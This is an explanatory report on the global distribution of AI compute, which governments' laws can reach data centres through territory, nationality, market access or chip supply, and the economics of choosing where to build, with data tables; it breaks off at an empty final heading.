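# Where AI Compute Gets Built and Whether Safety Rules Can Reach It

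## What is AI compute, and how can a law take hold of it?

AI compute is the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power those chips. Its construction is one of the largest building programmes in the world. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion for 2026 alone. Some governments compete for these data centres with fast permits, cheap power and tax breaks, while others refuse them.

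Many governments are also writing safety rules, which are legal duties meant to reduce serious harm from AI, such as testing a model before release, reporting incidents, or protecting the model from theft. Hosting the machines may not help a government enforce these rules, because a foreign company may run the machines for another foreign company, on chips that a third government can withhold.

### Chips, megawatts and distance

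Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to render images but which also turned out to suit the arithmetic behind neural networks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes a standard cabinet from Nvidia, the leading chip designer. It stands a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Fans can't remove all the heat from an AI cabinet like this, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air.

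Electricity is the main constraint on an AI data center, so the industry measures its size in megawatts. According to Epoch AI, 50 megawatts would power a small city like Albany, New York, and 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt) would power a mid-sized one like San Diego. Figures for the same site often differ because some cover only the computing equipment ("IT power"), while others give total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads and is 20 to 50 percent higher. Size is also measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has 824 megawatts of IT power, about a million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

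These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips create a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its "weights", until its outputs improve. In inference, they run the finished model for users. A training run takes far more compute than any one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Analysts disagree about how compute is now split between the two. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites both the International Energy Agency's view that energy use has shifted decisively towards inference and a 2025 report, co-written by Epoch AI, that found the trend unclear.

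Training can happen wherever there is power, because no user is waiting for a response. Inference may need to be near users, and Brookings calls it "latency-sensitive", meaning sensitive to the delay while data travels. For language models, this need is weak. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York and roughly four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model that writes 100 words a second needs ten seconds for a 1,000-word reply. Even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors agree that latency hardly matters in most uses today, though they expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Some countries' privacy and data laws also require certain work to stay inside their borders. Outside those cases, a company can serve users in Paris from Texas,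 so a country with many users has no guarantee of getting the data centres that serve them.

### The companies behind one building

A data centre described as "OpenAI's" involves several companies. The *developer* builds the AI model. The *operator* runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. Someone else may own the building, a chip supplier provides the hardware, and customers pay to use the model. The *host government* is the national, state or local government on whose territory the building stands.

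The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes a long chain of companies behind the Abilene site. Crusoe develops it, two investment firms own part of it, and JPMorgan lends the money. Oracle has taken a 15-year lease, pays for the Nvidia chips and rents them to OpenAI. So OpenAI, the AI developer associated with the project, owns neither the building nor the chips. At Colossus 1, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as the user.

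All of those companies are American, which keeps the legal position fairly simple. It is more complicated for the one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's chips, according to Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE*. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year.

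### Four hooks on one model

A hypothetical case shows how legal authority over AI compute is divided. A San Francisco company designs a model called Heron and trains it in Texas, in a data centre operated by an American cloud company. The developer then places a copy in Abu Dhabi, where the same cloud company runs the machines inside an Emirati firm's building. From there, the developer sells Heron's services to hospitals and banks in the European Union.

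A government needs a legal hook to apply its law to AI compute, meaning some connection between itself and the activity. Four such hooks matter here.

| Legal hook | What it attaches to | Who holds it over Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Property and conduct inside a government's borders | The United States, Texas and California over design and training; the UAE over the machines in Abu Dhabi |
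| Nationality | A country's own companies, wherever they act | The United States over the developer and the cloud operator; the UAE over the building's owner |
| Market access | The right to sell to customers in a jurisdiction | The European Union |
| Chip supply | Advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Chiefly the United States; also Taiwan and the Netherlands |

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies two old principles of international law, territory and nationality, to data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. European authorities could therefore argue that harm to a patient in Lyon gives them jurisdiction over Heron, even though no part of it runs in France. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own companies abroad,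 which gives Washington a claim on the American operator in Abu Dhabi. The same claim covers many other sites, because American companies operate 48 percent, by investment value, of the 775 non-US projects catalogued in the paper.

A government can use access to its market to regulate AI even if the country has no AI compute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looks at places where no leading developer has its headquarters. Their governments can't regulate a model when it is created, but their markets can give them a say over how companies deploy it and what companies must demonstrate first. The paper also relays the concern that compliance with AI law is "divisible" in a way that compliance with data-protection law was not, so the EU's rules may not spread beyond the EU. Heron's developer might meet European requirements for its European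 service and change nothing anywhere else.

A government can regulate AI compute through the chip supply if it can block the hardware. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government can use export law to decide whether its chips reach Abu Dhabi. OpenAI described Stargate UAE as closely coordinated with the US government. Taiwan and the Netherlands also have some of this power, because Taiwan has the chip factories and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

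Jurisdiction is a legal claim to apply one's rules, while leverage is the practical ability to make a company comply because refusing would leave it worse off. A government can have many grounds for jurisdiction and still lack leverage. Richardson and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that several governments may hold overlapping claims over one data centre, and that whether any claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

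Suppose the UAE ordered Heron's developer to hand over its safety test results. The order would have a sound territorial basis, but its force would depend on whether the developer had spare capacity elsewhere. If it had spare chips in Texas, it could move its European traffic there and leave the Emirati landlord with an empty data hall. If its other sites were all full, leaving would mean turning customers away, so the developer might well comply. The European Union would have no machines to seize, but it could still threaten the developer's European revenue.

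Analysts differ on how much power a host government has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily inspect, tax and bargain with a company that has sunk capital in its territory. But they add that the host does not automatically control the models there, and that a local copy of a model falls behind without updates from its developer. Brookings, writing from the American perspective, worries that host states could acquire "structural leverage" over the United States because relocation would be so expensive. Both arguments are based on how the business works, not on a case in which a host tried to use this power. The Abilene chain also suggests that the company with capital invested in a site is often not the company that a safety rule would address.

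### Why regulators turned to compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024 by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, was the fullest early statement of the idea of governing AI through its hardware. The lead author worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at universities and research institutes. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is physical, and they credit it with four useful properties.

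AI compute is *detectable* because a large site needs permits, a great deal of electricity and rows of chillers that show up on satellite images. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. This is not possible with a published algorithm, as the US government learned when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. It is also made by few companies. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

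The paper argues that these properties could let a government do three things: see who is building advanced AI, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off violators' access to compute. Its proposals range from simple reporting requirements to an international chip registry and hardware that a regulator could restrict remotely. The authors disagreed among themselves about which proposals were desirable, and they listed dangers including intrusions on privacy, concentration of power, and small specialised models that do harm with little compute.

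The case is much stronger for training than for inference. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run it elsewhere. Serving millions of people still takes a large data centre, so a regulator could find Heron's main service in Abu Dhabi, but it would struggle to find a stolen copy.

Detection also has limits. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but often not who is using it. Developers might also spread a training run over many smaller sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that advances in training methods could let developers who dislike regulation arrange their hardware to escape registration, even though nobody can hide the largest sites. Before the first gigawatt site opened, Epoch AI guessed that single-site training would remain the norm for about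 two more years.

A month after the Sastry paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making the operator responsible for finding out what happens inside the building. The proposal drew on the precedents of banks, which verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transfers, and airlines, which check passengers and refuse boarding. The operator would secure models against theft and take on three regulatory roles.

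- As record-keeper, it would log which customers used how much compute.
- As verifier, it would check who those customers are and whether their activity matches what they have told the regulator.
- As enforcer, it would limit or cut off a customer who broke the rules.

How well this could work depends on what an operator can see. Heim and colleagues conclude that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to estimate the compute it used. Heron's operator in Texas could therefore report that a very large run had taken place, and for whom. It could not confirm which data went into the model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.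 Some developers also run their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves. The paper argues that the duties should apply to internal use as well.

The same authors wrote that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since otherwise AI work could move to places with lighter oversight. Much of the later debate is about this problem.

By then, the United States had begun to try part of it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Grok 4 later used about five times that much. Owners of large clusters had to report their location and capacity, and cloud companies were to identify foreign customers who trained very capable models. The cluster rule covered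 only machines within a single data centre, so training distributed across several centres could escape it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The idea has since returned in a different form, through an export control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting the same chips in third countries. An operator in Abu Dhabi that wants American hardware now has reason to learn who ultimately owns each large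 customer, which is close to the record-keeping and identity checks that Heim and colleagues had in mind. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer's parent company is based, not on what the customer's model can do.

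## Where is AI compute today, and who runs it?

Of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, 72 percent is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries together have the remaining 18 percent or so. These are the newest figures, from late October 2026, and the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself.

Figures for 2025 are similar. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States has almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. They also estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the Amazon-Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity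 of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What the percentages count

The usual figures for 2025 come from lists of known clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled one from company announcements, a ranking of supercomputers and records of well-known AI models. The list includes any system that had AI chips and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. About 75 percent of the total performance on the list was in the United States and 15 percent in China.

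The list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but Pilz and colleagues believe the split between countries is still broadly representative. That may be right, but a search of public sources will tend to miss owners who don't disclose their computing capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds. Epoch AI, which hosted the list, has since retired it.

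Epoch AI's newer estimate is based on customs records and domestic chip production, so it doesn't depend on companies announcing their clusters. Its weakness is smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with chip smuggling. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

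Richardson and colleagues give a much lower American share, 54 percent. This figure comes from the market analysts at Synergy Research Group and measures the capacity of "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies. It includes all of that capacity, whether it is used to store photographs or to train AI models. Richardson and colleagues call the figure a share of "compute capacity", which makes it look comparable with the AI figures when it isn't.

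China ranks first in some counts. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) cites an OECD analysis of the TOP500 list of supercomputers, in which China had 32 percent of the machines and the United States had 25 percent. Most of those machines were not built for AI training. The paper's own count of places where customers can rent GPUs from a large cloud company also had China slightly ahead.

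| Source | What it measures | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI compute added since 2022, by country | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of known AI clusters | March 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Synergy | Capacity of hyperscale data centres, for AI or anything else | 2025 | 54% | no figure cited |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Cloud regions that offer GPUs | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
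| OECD | Supercomputers on the TOP500 list | 2023 | 25% | 32% |

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The cloud count was meant to find out which governments could regulate AI through the machines on their soil. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of three American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). These companies divide their networks into "cloud regions", groups of linked data centres near a named city, and customers choose the region where their work runs. For each region, the researchers looked up which Nvidia chips a customer could rent, mainly looking for the V100, launched in 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023.

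One study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Only 101, in 30 countries, offered GPUs, and just nine offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. China had more GPU regions than the United States (27 against 22), but most of its regions relied on the old V100.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training, and included the United States, China and 15 others, among them the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The "Compute South" was another 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland. They had nothing newer than the V100, which was probably too slow for training large models but adequate for inference. The rest of the world was "Compute Desert", where none of the six companies rented out GPUs.

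Each group has different options for regulation. A government in the Compute North could step in when a developer sends a model to a local data centre for training, for example by requiring an audit of the algorithm and data first. A government in the Compute South could decide which finished models may run on local machines but would have little say over how developers make them. Countries in the Desert depend on services that companies build and run under other governments' laws. Rich Desert countries can use diplomacy or pay for their own machines, but poor ones have few prospects of governing AI through compute.

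This scheme describes what governments could legally reach, but is much less informative about whether companies would comply. The researchers interviewed ten experts, who explained that developers outside the United States could usually send their training work to American regions without a serious loss of performance. A developer that wanted to avoid a Swedish audit could therefore train in Texas. The Compute South's power to screen models is also weaker than it looks, because a model that Brazil kept off its own machines could still serve users in Brazil from Virginia unless Brazil also restricted access to its market.

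The census had gaps, most of which the researchers acknowledged. A region with a handful of GPUs counted the same as one with many thousands, because cloud companies keep the quantities secret and none of the ten experts interviewed would disclose them. They agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip, so the true gap was likely wider than the counted one. The census also left out private clusters, government machines and Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Finland therefore fell in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The TPUs are an even bigger omission today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equal to around 5 million H100s, of which TPUs supply almost 4 million.

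The map is now three years old and needs redrawing, because access to some A100s is no longer a good measure of whether a country can host the training of a leading model. By March 2025 the largest known cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 newer chips and drew about 300 megawatts. Australia, Italy and South Korea each qualified for the Compute North with a single region that had A100s, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in any of them. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates was in the Compute Desert because none of its three cloud regions had GPUs, but it is now the site of the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster. A new map based on large training sites would probably have a much smaller North, with the United States far ahead of every other country in it.

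Government-owned machines are unlikely to change this soon. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI compute rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

Lehdonvirta and colleagues noted that a cloud company's nationality also matters but left it to later research. Richardson and colleagues studied it using their dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States.

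In mid-2024, researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about each of 193 countries, which was whether it had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They then consulted the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed all the data by hand. They found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded value of $360 billion.

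To identify the operators, the researchers labelled a list of well-known companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei, Alibaba and Orange, as operators by default. They then checked each case and removed the label where the company had supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
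| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up almost half of the total value, so the companies evidently ran many of the largest ones. Among projects that sources described as having AI uses, the American share of the value was 56 percent. The Chinese figure of 5 percent includes data centres that Chinese companies ran inside China. Outside China, they accounted for 6 percent of projects and only 1 percent of the value, mostly in Africa and South Asia. The researchers found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

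The paper concludes that foreign companies operated about 53 percent of the value. That seems slightly too high, because it adds American companies' 48 percent to Chinese companies' full 5 percent and so counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49 percent. Both figures are far above the 11 percent that the researchers could trace to domestic operators.

The largest gap in the data is the 36 percent of project value with no identified operator. Some of these projects were still plans, and their sponsors may not have chosen or announced an operator. The American share of the sample is at least 48 percent, and would be 84 percent if all the unknown operators were American. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent.

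The sample may not represent projects worldwide, though. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, so the sample probably overstates the American share. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have turned up more national prestige projects and fewer ordinary commercial ones. Investment is a rough proxy for computing power, since land and labour costs vary by country and large buyers get discounts. Some of the money may never be spent on chips, since 12 percent of the projects had reported delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or other serious setbacks. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before OpenAI announced Stargate UAE and much of the current building boom took place.

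### A map by location and a map by operator

A data centre in Abu Dhabi counts as the UAE's if compute is classified by location, but may count as American if it is classified by operator. Richardson and colleagues combined the two measures to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some jurisdiction over. They took Synergy's figure of 54 percent for compute on American soil and added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent to account for US operators abroad, which gives 76 percent. Replacing the 48 percent with the US operator share for AI projects raises the total to 80 percent.

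The 54 percent is the wrong input for AI, but replacing it barely changes the result. Epoch AI's 72 percent and China's 10 percent leave another 18 percent. If American operators account for 56 percent of that remainder, their total is about 82 percent. This is a rough estimate because it mixes figures from different years and assumes that dollar amounts track the number of chips.

Counting AI compute by who runs it instead of where it is located raises the United States' already very large share by about ten percentage points. The difference matters more to other countries, because American companies may run over half of the AI compute outside the United States and China, which gives Washington a claim over it that competes with the host country's.

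Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) maps compute a third way, by who owns the chips. It shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, about half of China's share by location. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, could account for much of the difference. Google's holdings imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would add roughly three percentage points to the Chinese share.

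The Chinese ownership figure also excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, before November's new licence requirement, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally legal under American export rules. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by owner and operator, so they appear in none of the Chinese totals.

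The same split between companies and territory appears in the rest of the AI industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries had a position in each. Switzerland held nine positions through companies headquartered there and one through production on its territory. Vietnam held one through its own companies and four through foreign-owned activity on its territory. They conclude that neither kind of connection by itself gives a government control.

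None of these maps shows which developers use the chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, but those cloud companies have many other customers. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. A country could therefore host a large amount of AI compute even if few or none of the most advanced models are trained there.

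## What decides where an AI data centre is built?

The financial model behind the Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is the most detailed public account of why companies build AI data centres in some countries rather than others. Its main result is that when a site gets electricity matters more than what that electricity costs. Other evidence mostly supports this for the United States, but the model's ranking of countries is much less reliable.

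### One data centre in ten countries

The researchers estimated what a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They assumed that a big technology company would own it and pay for it out of its own cash flow. For each country, they put together the costs of chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes, along with the revenue and the date of first operation.

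The site uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which rent for $10 an hour at first and are busy 70 percent of the time. It reaches full capacity after a year and then earns nearly $200 million a month. That monthly income could drop into the tens of millions as newer chips come out. The company replaces its chips every four years.

To value a site, the researchers added up twelve years of cash flows and a final value of eight times the site's average annual earnings. They discounted future amounts by about 6 percent a year, their estimate of what capital costs these companies after inflation. By this method, a typical US site was worth about $10 billion. They then changed one input at a time to see how much value the site lost.

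| Change to the US site | Value lost over its life |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Price of on-site gas turbines doubles | $168 million |
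| Federal tax break on new equipment disappears | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The "moderate" tariff is 20 percent on servers assembled in Taiwan, and buyers pay 60 percent of it. In the study, the one-year delay costs about $550 million, roughly a quarter more than doubling the electricity price. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual American rate for power if that gets its chips running a year sooner.

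### Why a lost year costs so much

When a data centre is finished late, the money already spent on land, steel and wages earns nothing in the meantime, and a company that borrowed the money keeps paying interest. Delays seldom leave chips sitting in a warehouse today, because the chips usually arrive at the end of construction, but they could if companies commit to fixed delivery dates. An AI developer whose compute comes late may also have to release its next model late, and may lose customers to a rival.

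Most other costs vary too little between countries to make up for this. Chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere, account for about 80 percent of capital spending, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The model uses around 70 percent, from Epoch AI. Land accounts for about 1 percent. India has much cheaper construction labour than the United States, but still ranks below it because Indian projects take longer.

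The size of the loss mostly reflects the discount rate, because in the model a late site does roughly the same business a year later. At a discount rate of 6 percent, moving every cost and receipt back by a year takes 5.7 percent off the total, which is close to the model's loss of about 5.5 percent. The loss would be about 3 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent, and about 9 percent at a rate of 10 percent. The figure is probably too low for a developer racing its rivals, because the model values compute at its rental price and leaves out the advantage of having a better AI model first.

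The order of the table also depends on the size of the changes the researchers chose to compare. A year is a realistic difference in building time between two countries, but electricity prices can differ by more than the doubling used in the table. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. In their model, losses rise in proportion to the price, so tripling it would cost the US site about $880 million. Britain's ten extra months of building time would cost between $353 million and $543 million. By the model's own figures, expensive power costs Britain more than slow construction does, so the study's claim that time "swamps every other factor" is too strong.

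### Time to power

Time to power is the time from a project's approval until its chips are running. The Carnegie estimates average two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it generates its own electricity until it is connected.

| Country | Time to power | What speeds or slows it |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months | Officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first |
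| United States | 24 months | On-site gas power, and quick approval in states such as Texas |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 months | More than half of recent grid upgrades have run late |
| Germany | 42 months | One of Europe's most congested grids |

Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. Germany's existing cloud data centres are part of its problem because they have used up spare grid capacity around hubs like Frankfurt.

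A company can usually build a data centre faster than a utility can connect it to the grid. The University of Florida quotes a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a typical data centre on a new site takes two to three years to develop, while the grid studies and upgrades it needs take four to eight. The delay has several causes, and a government can do more about some of them than others.

One factor is the queue for grid connections. Before a grid operator connects a large new user or power plant, it studies whether the network can cope. In the United States, new power plants waited an average of five years for a connection in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Wind and solar projects are smaller and more numerous than the plants the process was designed for. Companies also lengthen the queue by requesting connections for sites they may never build. Industry insiders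 cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues say applicants drop two-thirds of data-centre requests when they have to pay.

The supply of electrical equipment also affects where data centres are built. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between long-distance lines and users, now take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, up from one before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each one to order, and skilled workers are scarce. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that new transmission lines take ten years on average, partly because local communities resist them. South Korea's line from its east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule.

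Grid rules also affect where data centres are built. Most American grid operators make a new power plant wait until the surrounding lines are strong enough for the busiest hours of the year. Texas connects the plant first and requires it to cut its output when the lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the rest of the country.

Permits are harder to measure. In January 2025, the company building OpenAI's Abilene site applied to Texas for a permit to run ten gas turbines and received it eleven days later. The first phase was running 13 or 16 months after work began (the study gives both figures). By contrast, the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data centre.

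Carnegie's country estimates leave out the first round of site selection, land permits and planning. Companies rarely publish dates for this stage, and specialist firms often prepare sites in advance and sell them. An industry operator told the researchers that the stage is less of a bottleneck than power because companies pursue permits at several sites at once. That may be true for large companies with many sites to choose from, but leaving the stage out means the estimates can't show how much time a strict planning system adds before a project is approved. The estimates also assume a favourable location within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.

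### Generating power on site

A company that can't wait for a grid connection can make its own electricity. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because it reaches the data centre without passing through the utility's meter. It usually comes from gas turbines or large gas engines. xAI installed about 460 megawatts of turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee, but cut back after a 150-megawatt grid connection was ready. The Abilene site also started on gas.

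Phillips-Robins and colleagues used Epoch AI's records of 20 American sites to calculate that data centres relying mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months to reach first operation, compared with 25 months for those relying on the grid. They expected future projects to be slower, so they raised the figures to 18 and 30 months. They write that American building times would be more like Germany's without on-site power.

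But on-site power has limits, and most operators treat it as a bridge until the grid connection arrives.

Gas turbines are now scarce. The Carnegie researchers report waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites quotes of four to seven years. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, take only three or four months but cost much more.

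On-site electricity also costs more than grid power in most places, because the operator has to buy spare generators and often batteries to keep the chips running when a generator breaks down. The exhaust causes both political and environmental problems. Google is building a gas plant for a Texas data centre that could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco.

The last difficulty with on-site gas is scale. It works well for a few hundred megawatts, but contractors have little experience running a gigawatt this way, and the largest planned sites will need several gigawatts.

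The availability of power is one reason a 100-megawatt model may not apply to the biggest projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the finances are similar because most costs rise in proportion to the number of chips, but the supply of power does not rise in the same way. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of the power generated in the United States, but it would be 25 percent in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. A single 3.3-gigawatt site planned by Microsoft would take about 9 percent of Britain's power. Many countries could host the 100-megawatt data centre in the Carnegie model, but far fewer could host many of the largest ones.

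### Which country comes first?

In the Carnegie ranking, the UAE is first, the United States second and Germany last. The order is sensitive to small changes. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects took a year less. The baseline excludes the war with Iran, and in a scenario for a prolonged conflict, the UAE drops to sixth.

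Phillips-Robins and colleagues are open about the model's weaknesses, and some of them are serious enough to change the ranking.

The first uncertainty is in the building times. The American figure draws on a decent sample, but the researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in the others. For connections to the Indian grid, they relied mainly on two Colt projects. The UAE's figure of 22 months comes largely from Epoch AI's forecast for a single project, Stargate UAE, which was not yet running. Times also vary widely within one country. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Given that range, the two-month difference between the UAE and the United States means very little.

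A two-month delay can't fully explain the UAE's lead. In the model, a UAE site is worth 3.5 percent more than an American one, or about $350 million, but even a three-month delay costs only $178 million. Taxes or other differences must account for much of the rest, unless that gap is a quirk of the arithmetic.

The model discounts by whole years, so one more month of delay can push billions of dollars of chip purchases into the following year and make the project look *more* valuable. This is why a six-month delay costs almost two-thirds as much as a full year. The researchers say discounting this way doesn't significantly change their results, which is probably right for a gap of a year or more, but not for a gap of a couple of months.

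The model's biggest problem is its assumption that a chip earns the same revenue in every country. To test this, the researchers compared what Amazon and Google charge for an older generation of chips. In most of the ten countries, prices were within a 10 percent band, but in South Korea they were 23 percent higher.

A 10 percent band is wide in this model because costs stay fixed when prices rise. A 5 percent increase in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the value of the site. At the same rate, a 10 percent increase would add about 17 percent, three times the loss from a year's delay. South Korea's higher prices would outweigh its slow construction several times over and might put it at the top of the table. Those prices are for cloud customers, mostly for inference, and new data centres could bring them down. Still, the differences the model leaves out are larger than most of those it ranks.

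Demand also changes how much the other factors matter. When data centres are very profitable, tax rates matter more because there is more profit to tax. If rents fall and margins shrink, the price of electricity matters more. The Carnegie numbers reflect a boom, with GB200 chips renting for at least $10.50 an hour on the open market in May 2026.

### How much does the price of electricity matter?

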